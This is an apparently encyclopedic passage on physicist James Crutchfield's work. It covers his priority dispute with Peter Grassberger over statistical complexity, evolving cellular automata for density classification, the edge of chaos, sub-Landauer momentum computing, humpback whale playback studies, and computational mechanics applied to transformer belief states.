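Grassberger had a personal stake in the theory because he believed he had invented most of it. In August 2017 he posted the first version of his long critique and a one-page *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"* (2017). Crutchfield answered in October, in the article where he also describes his early training.

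According to Grassberger, his 1986 work already contained the main concepts under other names. He called statistical complexity "true measure complexity" and later "forecasting complexity". His "minimal deterministic automata" were ε-machines, and the nodes of their graphs were causal states. He called excess entropy "effective measure complexity", and he had shown that it never exceeds the forecasting complexity and is usually smaller.

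Crutchfield has confirmed much of this. He and Shalizi report that the 1986 paper defined complexity as the least average information needed for optimal prediction, and that it used the excess entropy as a lower bound. This is the same quantity as statistical complexity, which came three years later. Crutchfield and Young knew of the 1986 paper, since they cited it in 1989.

The two sides disagree over how complete the earlier theory was. Shalizi and Crutchfield object that Grassberger left "optimal prediction" undefined and did not say how to construct the predictor's states. They add that his predictors required knowledge of the system's equations. Grassberger asks how he could have published exact formulas and numerical values without proper definitions. He says he merged nodes with the same forecasting ability, using a small extension of a textbook algorithm, but concedes that he gave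 no details in 1986 and only a sketch in 1988. This merging is very close to the causal-state rule. Crutchfield and Young's addition was to apply the rule directly to the pasts of any process, with no model given in advance.

Cosma Shalizi divides the credit similarly in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, where he calls the quantity the "Grassberger-Crutchfield-Young" complexity. He credits Grassberger with the idea and Crutchfield and Young with making it fully operational. Shalizi was Crutchfield's co-author on the main theorems, so he had no obvious reason to favor Grassberger. He also notes that the philosopher Wesley Salmon and a researcher named Knight had each devised more general constructions earlier, so neither party was first with the underlying idea.

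Grassberger also complained that Crutchfield claimed to have introduced excess entropy in a 1983 paper with Norman Packard, which used the name for something else. Crutchfield agreed that the 1983 quantity was not excess entropy and called it a normalised stand-in for one term of excess entropy. He said that he, Packard and Rob Shaw already knew about excess entropy, and that Packard's 1982 thesis used it. Grassberger accepted the point about the thesis and acknowledged that Shaw had defined excess entropy before him. On dates alone, the Santa Cruz group came first with excess entropy and Grassberger came first with forecasting complexity.

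The most personal claim, and the least supported, is Grassberger's account of a workshop that he says he and Crutchfield attended in 1987. Grassberger says he gave a talk there and explained forecasting complexity and its relation to excess entropy in detail. Crutchfield replied that the claims to precedence rest on "false memories" and that nobody could substantiate them. Neither man produced a programme, letter or witness. The list of invited talks in Crutchfield's curriculum vitae begins in 1989, so it does not help.

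If the conversations took place, Crutchfield missed one of their main points. Grassberger says he explained that excess entropy is usually smaller than forecasting complexity, yet in 1989 Crutchfield and Young wrote that the two were "simply proportional". That mistake would be odd in someone who had just copied the theory, but someone who half remembered a conversation might also make it. Credit does not depend on the workshop in any case, since the 1986 paper was in print and Crutchfield and Young cited it.

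### Errors in the early papers

"Simply proportional" is wrong as a general statement. The ratio of excess entropy to statistical complexity is 1 for strict alternation and about 0.27 for the process with no two 0s in a row. Crutchfield later corrected the error in his own work. In 1997 he and David Feldman showed that, in one-dimensional chains of spins, the statistical complexity equals the excess entropy plus a multiple of the entropy rate, and in 1999 he and Shalizi proved the general inequality. In *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009), Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney tried to explain why the quantities differ, which they called a long-standing puzzle. Grassberger was annoyed to find others credited with an inequality that he had published first, in 1986.

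He also argued that the early algorithms for building ε-machines from data were wrong. His own method starts with a tree of all the observed strings and the probability of each symbol that follows them. It attaches the ends of the tree to earlier nodes by dropping the oldest symbols, then merges nodes that have the same successors with the same probabilities. For the process with no two 0s in a row, the nodes for "1", "01" and "11" merge into state A, and the node for "0" becomes state B. One other node remains, representing an observer who has seen no symbols yet and gives 0 a probability of 1/3. The process never returns to that node, so it is transient, whereas A and B are recurrent.

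The 1989 paper included a graph for the logistic map at the onset of chaos. The graph covers strings of up to 16 symbols and has 47 recurrent nodes. Grassberger finds that 16 recurrent and 15 transient nodes are enough.

Crutchfield answered in general terms that Grassberger had confused several legitimate methods. Some record only which strings can occur, while others also estimate their probabilities, and the resulting graphs serve different purposes. This does not justify the 47-node graph, because Grassberger says his smaller graph is minimal for both purposes. He also considered whether the original might describe paths still approaching the attractor, and found that it did not. Crutchfield did not discuss the 47-node graph or say what purpose it served.

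Crutchfield also did not respond to a complaint about another figure in the 1989 paper, which showed a single peak in complexity for the logistic map. Grassberger attributes the peak to the use of strings of one fixed length and says better estimates show a much more intricate curve. Crutchfield's broader answer was that modern methods had largely replaced the early ones, making the criticisms "moot". That is a reasonable defence of the current field, but it does not show that the old results were correct.

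### Learning an ε-machine from data

Grassberger objected to the title "Inferring Statistical Complexity" because the paper did not infer complexity from measurements. Crutchfield replied that he had used "inferring" in its dictionary sense of drawing a conclusion from evidence, and agreed that the paper was not about statistical inference.

In a long record of fair coin tosses, heads might come up 51% of the time after heads and 50% of the time after tails. If the analyst attributes the difference to chance, there is one causal state and the complexity is 0, but if the analyst treats it as real, there are two states and the complexity is about 1 bit. Even an arbitrarily small difference can therefore add a whole bit. Grassberger makes this point with a similar example and adds that more data do not remove the problem, because as the uncertainty shrinks, so do the differences that the analyst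 must judge.

Crutchfield wrote that causal-state splitting, a popular method for inferring ε-machines from data, often produces more and more states as the data grow, and that he avoids it. He recommended a later approach, Bayesian structural inference, which lists candidate ε-machines and calculates the probability that each one produced the data. He said it works well even on very small data sets. Grassberger later countered that its users had tried it only on extremely simple models.

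They also disagree about what a good method should find. Grassberger considers a process whose rule depends on whether runs of 1s have odd or even length. A very small graph describes it exactly, but statistics on strings of up to eight symbols support only a larger one. He thinks an algorithm that chooses the small graph without further evidence has failed, because it has guessed what a human had in mind. Crutchfield wants methods that discover patterns, and he complains that statisticians usually assume in advance what kind of model produced the data. Grassberger's caution is easier to defend for a single forecast, but scientists who never made such guesses would find few laws.

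### Finite and infinite pasts

Grassberger thought the most serious mistake was the claim that causal states divide all pasts into groups that do not overlap. In his example with the hidden tosses, an observer should think A and B equally likely both before seeing anything and after seeing "01", so both situations belong to one node. But having seen nothing is compatible with every possible past, so this node overlaps with all the others.

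Crutchfield replied that the 1989 paper used infinitely long pasts, and that later papers defined other kinds of state for observers who have seen only a few symbols. He has the better argument on this point, because an infinite past in Grassberger's example almost certainly contains a 0, and the number of 1s since the last 0 puts it in exactly one group. The groups overlap only when a short record is used to represent every infinite past compatible with it. Grassberger's definition suits a real forecaster, who has to start observing at some point, but it does not refute theorems about infinite pasts. Grassberger also said that the proofs he considered technically wrong could probably be fixed easily.

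In a note dated April 2018, Grassberger wrote that Crutchfield had refuted none of his precise points. He returned to the subject in 2024 with a comment on three papers by Alexandra Jurgens and Crutchfield, and revised the comment in November 2025.

Those papers deal with processes like the hidden tosses, in which a small mechanism can produce infinitely many causal states. The observer's knowledge at any moment is a set of probabilities for the hidden states, called a mixed state, and each new symbol changes it by a fixed formula. In *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020), Jurgens and Crutchfield treat these changes as a chaotic system and use it to calculate the entropy rate. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) covers cases in which the statistical complexity is infinite, and introduces a dimension that measures how fast the required memory grows as the observer records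 the probabilities more finely. The third paper concerns the "ambiguity rate", the rate at which an observer can discard information about the past and still forecast perfectly.

Grassberger (2025), in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield*, says the method in the first paper is just the forward algorithm, a standard tool that he and Domenico Zambella had rediscovered in 1988. Jurgens and Crutchfield credit the statistician David Blackwell with introducing the mixed states more than half a century earlier. Grassberger also denies that Claude Shannon introduced the ambiguity rate, saying Shannon used the word "ambiguity" once, as a synonym for another quantity.

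Grassberger's main mathematical objection again concerns the length of the past. Jurgens and Crutchfield say that the mixed states are in general uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include them all. Grassberger says they are always countable, because an observer has seen only finitely many symbols and all finite strings can be listed. He compares them with the fractions, which are countable even though the real numbers they approach are not. Each claim is true under its own definitions, and Shalizi and Crutchfield had already allowed for a continuum of causal states in 1999.

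The numerical criticism could be more serious. The formulas for the dimension and the ambiguity rate depend on whether different symbols produce overlapping sets of mixed states. Grassberger argues that Jurgens and Crutchfield confused overlaps between these sets with overlaps between their closures, which also include the limit points. For one example, they give an ambiguity rate of 0.4499 bits. Grassberger says the correct value is 0, because he checked histories of up to ten symbols and found no two that gave the same forecast.

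That check does not settle the matter for infinite pasts, because two pasts can give different forecasts at every finite length but the same forecast in the limit. An observer could then discard whatever distinguishes them. Deciding who is right about the number would require an agreed definition and a new calculation. Neither Jurgens nor Crutchfield seems to have published an answer, although Grassberger thanks two of Crutchfield's former co-authors, Sarah Marzen and Paul Riechers, for useful discussions.

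In his comment, Grassberger also suggests a way to handle processes whose perfect forecasts would require infinite memory, which is to measure how quickly the memory grows as the forecasts approach perfection. If an approximate forecaster's entropy rate exceeds the true one by δh, he expects its memory to grow roughly as δh to the power −α, and he proposes α as the measure of complexity. This measure would apply to any process with stable statistics, and it would show how much more memory each improvement in accuracy requires.

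## The Santa Fe Institute and UC Davis, 1990 to 2026

From 1990 to 1997 Crutchfield held posts at both Berkeley and the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico that specialises in complex systems. He dates his first involvement with the institute to 1989 in his profile on its website, *James Crutchfield*. His curriculum vitae shows that he joined the external faculty in 1990, left Berkeley to become a research professor at the institute in September 1997, and stayed until June 2004. He directed two of its research programmes, one on computation, dynamics and inference and the other on networks. In 2000 he co-founded the Art & Science Laboratory in Santa Fe.

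He became a professor of physics at UC Davis in July 2004 and director of its Complexity Sciences Center in July 2007. According to his curriculum vitae, his external post at Santa Fe ended in June 2007, but the institute still lists him as an external professor. In 2026 his page at the Complexity Sciences Center described him as a distinguished professor emeritus and the center's director.

### The Complexity Sciences Center

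The Complexity Sciences Center studies how order and chaos emerge in systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids, insect colonies and online networks. It has more than 30 researchers, from graduate students to faculty, who work on networks, the physics of information, evolution and collective behaviour. They teach students from physics, mathematics, computer science, biology and engineering, in courses that range from nonlinear dynamics to the physics of information.

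Much of the money has come from the US Department of Defense. Campus Technology's *Researchers Get $12.5 Million To Study Network Complexity* (2013) reported that the center won two five-year grants of $6.25 million each in September 2013. Raissa D'Souza, a professor of engineering and computer science, led a project on networks that depend on one another, with Crutchfield as co-investigator. One of its questions was how a power failure can disrupt gas supplies several states away. According to the Complexity Sciences Center's *Funding Opportunities*, Crutchfield led the other project, on "information engines", tiny devices whose energy use depends on the information they process. UC Davis' *Army Awards $1.5M to Study Emergent Computation* describes a later three-year award to Crutchfield and colleagues, including Michael Roukes of Caltech, to predict and program emergent behaviour.

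The center has also worked with artists. UC Davis describes a virtual installation by Meredith Tromble in which viewers could handle images from scientists' dreams, including a physicist's dream of lecturing to daisies.

### Evolving cellular automata

At Santa Fe, Crutchfield worked with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on how parts that interact only with their neighbours can solve a problem that concerns the whole system. Their test case was a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of the three cells on each side. The cells should all end up as 1 if the ring starts with more 1s than 0s, and as 0 otherwise.

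A computer with a counter can do this easily, but no cell in the ring has access to the total. The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority value among itself and its six nearest neighbours. This quickly produces solid blocks of 0s and solid blocks of 1s. Cells at the border between two blocks still match their local majority, so the blocks stop changing and the ring never reaches an answer.

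Seven cells can hold 128 different patterns, and a rule is a table that gives the next value for each one. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, or about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many to check. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, describe how they searched with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection:

1. Start with 100 random tables.
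2. Run each table on 100 starting rings, half with a majority of 1s and half with a majority of 0s, and score it by the fraction it gets completely right.
3. Keep the 20 best tables unchanged.
4. Make 80 new tables by joining the first part of one good table to the last part of another, then changing two entries at random.
5. Repeat for 100 generations, with new starting rings each time.

The starting rings ranged evenly from almost all 0s to almost all 1s, which made many of them easy. When the researchers instead set each cell by a coin toss, almost every ring had nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and the algorithm rarely found any improvement to build on. They kept those harder rings for the final test.

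In most of the 300 runs, the algorithm found a crude strategy. One such rule turned the whole ring to 0s unless the ring contained a block of about seven 1s, which the rule then expanded to fill the ring. This scored about 90% on the training rings, where long blocks of 1s usually meant a majority of 1s. It did much worse on the coin-toss rings, especially large ones. A ring of 999 coin tosses almost always contains seven 1s in a row, whichever value has the majority, so the rule gives the same answer nearly every time.

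A few runs produced something better. The table shows the share of 10,000 coin-toss rings that three rules classified correctly.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expanding blocks | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Best evolved rule | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |

The best evolved rule starts much like the local majority rule, by forming solid blocks. The border stays still where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right. Where 0s on the left meet 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s spreads in both directions at one cell per step.

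Suppose the ring has settled into one block of 60 0s and one of 89 1s. The checkerboard spreads into both blocks at the same speed, so it crosses the 0s first, after 60 steps, and reaches the still border on their far side. The collision creates a new border that moves at three cells per step, with 1s behind it and checkerboard ahead. This border catches the checkerboard's other edge after another 60 steps, leaving only 1s. If the block of 0s had been the larger one, the same process in reverse would have left only 0s. The rule compares the widths of the two blocks, although no cell counts them. It makes mistakes partly because the first few steps turn mixed stretches into solid ones, losing the exact count.

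Mitchell and Crutchfield found this strategy, which they could not have read from the table's 128 entries, with a technique that Crutchfield had developed with James Hanson as part of computational mechanics. The technique identifies regions with a simple repeating pattern, here all 0s, all 1s and checkerboard, and removes them from a picture of the ring over time. This leaves the moving borders between regions, which they called particles. The particles carry information across the ring, and their collisions combine it. According to the Complexity Sciences Center's *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, the group used the particle description to predict how accurate evolved rules would be, which is good evidence that it captures how the rules work.

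The particles also helped explain how the rule evolved. A checkerboard had appeared by generation 8, but it was useless at first, since removing it from the rule left the score unchanged. By generation 16 the checkerboard was helping to compare blocks, but the border that was supposed to stay still drifted at half a cell per step, so the smaller block sometimes won. In generation 18 the algorithm found a rule that kept the border still. Mitchell and colleagues compared this to exaptation in biology, in which a trait that originally had no use acquires one through natural selection.

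Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had already used this strategy in a similar rule, which they designed in 1978 for research on reliable computation. Their rule was more accurate than the evolved one. Later searches did better, and the rules in *Gene Expression Programming* reached about 82.5%. Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no single rule of this kind can be perfect.

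Fukś's *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* showed, however, that two rules used one after the other can classify density perfectly. The first rule moves each 1 into the cell on its right if that cell holds a 0, like cars in traffic. This keeps the number of 1s the same but spreads them out. If 0s are in the majority, eventually no two 1s are adjacent, while some 0s still are. The second rule then gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two nearest neighbours, so the adjacent 0s spread until they fill the ring.

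### The edge of chaos

The project began as a check on work by Norman Packard, Crutchfield's former colleague in the Santa Cruz group. Packard and Chris Langton, an artificial life researcher, had proposed that complex computation is most likely near the transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour, the "edge of chaos". A very orderly system cannot send information far, and a chaotic one scrambles it.

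Langton classified rules by the fraction of 1s in their tables. A typical rule soon settles down when that fraction is close to 0 or 1, and behaves chaotically when it is around one half. For rules with seven-cell neighbourhoods, Packard put the transitions between these behaviours at about 0.25 and 0.80. He then evolved rules for the majority task and reported that they clustered near those values, as if evolution favoured the edge of chaos.

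Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993) and got a different result. Over 30 runs, their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were near Packard's transitions. They also showed why a good rule should have a fraction near one half. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a table with many more 0s than 1s will remove 1s from some rings where they have a slight majority, and may produce the wrong answer. The rule by Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin has a fraction of exactly one half, in the middle of the supposedly chaotic range, yet it behaves in an orderly way and does the task well.

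Some of the clustering was unrelated to success at the task. Most possible tables have roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so random changes push a population towards that balance. When the researchers turned selection off, the rules reached it within about ten generations. Selection then pushed them slightly to one side, because a rule that expands blocks of 1s works better if it turns most other patterns to 0s, and the reverse holds for a rule that expands blocks of 0s. Of the 30 runs, 14 moved to one side and 16 to the other.

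The team could not explain Packard's result. They lacked some details of his method, and adding a version of his procedure for keeping the population diverse made little difference. Their work removed the main experimental support for the claim that evolution favours the edge of chaos, but it did not disprove the general idea. The symmetry of the majority task sets the best fraction in advance, so the task was a poor test of the idea. Crutchfield and Young had earlier linked a system's memory to the onset of chaos in the logistic map, and the team cited that result in the 1993 paper without withdrawing it.

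Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield also questioned the emphasis on universal computation, the ability to run any program. A cellular automaton may have this ability only when started from a carefully engineered pattern that would almost never occur in nature. They thought it more useful to ask what a system computes from ordinary starting conditions, the question computational mechanics was meant to answer.

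### Momentum computing

At Davis, Crutchfield studied the energy needed to process information. The physicist Rolf Landauer had argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022), Ray and Crutchfield estimate that present transistor technology uses 1,000 to 10,000 times that amount of energy per operation.

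They designed a device that swaps a bit, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, using less energy than Landauer's amount. The bit can be pictured as a particle in one of two valleys, the left representing 0 and the right 1. During a swap, the particle must pass through the same positions whichever side it starts from, so its position alone doesn't show where it started. Its direction of motion does if the swap is fast, but in a slow swap, collisions with the surroundings randomise the motion.

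The design therefore replaces the two valleys with a single bowl for half a swing, so that a particle released on the left arrives on the right. It then restores the valleys and recovers nearly all the energy it put in. The proposed device is a superconducting circuit with Josephson junctions, the components whose noise Crutchfield had studied in 1980. Its electrical state serves as the particle, and a swap takes nanoseconds. The circuit also has a second oscillation, which must complete a whole number of cycles during the swap.

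This does not violate Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information, because a swap erases nothing. A whole computer would see the same energy saving only if it erased almost no information. Three coupled devices could form a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits when a third is 1 and is enough to build any reversible computation. The 2022 results came from detailed simulations, although the researchers had already used a device of this type in experiments on erasing bits. The circuit operates at around 1 kelvin, so a fair comparison with ordinary chips must include the energy used for cooling.

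### Humpback whales

Crutchfield's later interests include whale communication. In August 2021, researchers on a boat in southeast Alaska exchanged calls for 20 minutes with Twain, a female humpback at least 38 years old. Crutchfield and his student Alexandra Jurgens wrote their own account of the encounter in 2023, but he was not a co-author of the peer-reviewed study, *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023).

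The team had recorded a "whup", thought to be a contact call, from a group of nine whales that included Twain. The next day they played it 38 times through an underwater speaker. Twain stayed within 100 metres of the boat and called 36 times. The researchers recorded no whups in the 20 minutes before or after the playback. Observers on deck, who did not know when the calls were playing, noted signs of agitation partway through, and then Twain swam away.

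Twain was probably responding to the playback, given the silence before and after. McCowan and colleagues go further and call the exchange intentional, partly because her calls matched the playback's timing most closely at the start. But after the first three playbacks the operators were adjusting their timing to hers, which may explain some of the matching. They also did not know which whale had made the original call, and it may have been Twain herself. One whale's response to a single repeated sound cannot show what the call means or that either side communicated anything beyond its presence.

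In August 2023 Crutchfield and Jurgens returned to Alaska with an array of underwater microphones that records each sound and the direction it came from. The recordings could help researchers tell which whale is calling.

### "The Dreams of Theory" and artificial science

In *The dreams of theory*, Crutchfield (2014) argued that data collection and computing power had outrun theory. He criticised "Data Literalism", the belief that enough data makes theory unnecessary, and "Computationalism", the belief that a detailed simulation is itself a theory. He countered that a simulation with hundreds of adjustable parts can be as hard to understand as the natural system it models, and that a programmer can write ten lines of code for the logistic map without understanding everything it does. In his view, a good theory is compact enough to show which mechanisms produce the behaviour.

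His main example of success without understanding was machine translation. He described translation programs as large tables that return the closest match to the input, and compared them to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which someone handles Chinese text by following instructions without knowing the language. This description was too simple even for the programs of the time, which broke sentences into phrases and recombined them, and it does not fit the neural networks that replaced them. Crutchfield also wrote that neural networks classify data well but "do not elucidate mechanisms". His broader point still holds, since a scientist can make a correct prediction without knowing why it is correct.

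Since 1989, Crutchfield had hoped for an "artificial science", which he defined as "the automated extraction of theories from data". In his research statement, he distinguishes recognising a pattern, which means matching data to a template someone has already supplied, from discovering one that nobody has seen before. Computational mechanics was his attempt to make such discovery possible. He expected machines capable of it to help theorists tackle more complex systems rather than replace them.

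More than one theory always fits a finite set of data, as the dispute with Grassberger over learning ε-machines showed. A program that extracts theories therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. Crutchfield's rule is to prefer the smallest model that fits, and a person has to supply that preference before the program processes any data.

### Neural networks

Researchers later used computational mechanics to look for mechanisms inside neural networks. Paul Riechers and Sarah Marzen, who had both written papers with Crutchfield, co-wrote *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) with other researchers. The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next symbol from simple processes with hidden states. In one process with three hidden states, an observer's beliefs about them (the mixed states that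 Jurgens and Crutchfield studied) are points in a triangle, and the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a shape with structure at every scale. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, found the flat projection that best matched the beliefs, and saw the same fractal. Training had rewarded the network only for predicting the next symbol, but these beliefs also contain what an observer needs to predict the symbols after that. The match shows that the network holds this information in an easily readable form, but further tests are needed to show how a network uses it.

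Later work extended the approach from prediction to action. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of how an environment responds to any possible action from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In their example, the environment has a hidden bit, and the agent can either reset it at random or leave it alone and take another noisy reading. An agent free to take any number of readings could reach infinitely many beliefs about the bit, while one that always resets after one or two readings reaches only a few. A network trained on the second agent's records could therefore predict them perfectly without having a model of what a long series of readings would reveal.

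Crutchfield contributed the earlier theory, especially causal states and the work with Jurgens and others on how an observer's beliefs change. Other people ran the experiments on transformers, and he is not an author of either paper.

In September 2025 the Santa Fe Institute hosted a week-long working group that Crutchfield organised with Marzen and Jurgens. They planned to prepare a review of computational mechanics for physicists, many of whom still rely on models that use only a fixed number of recent symbols. Such models fail even on Grassberger's example of odd and even runs of 1s, because a run can be longer than any fixed number of symbols.
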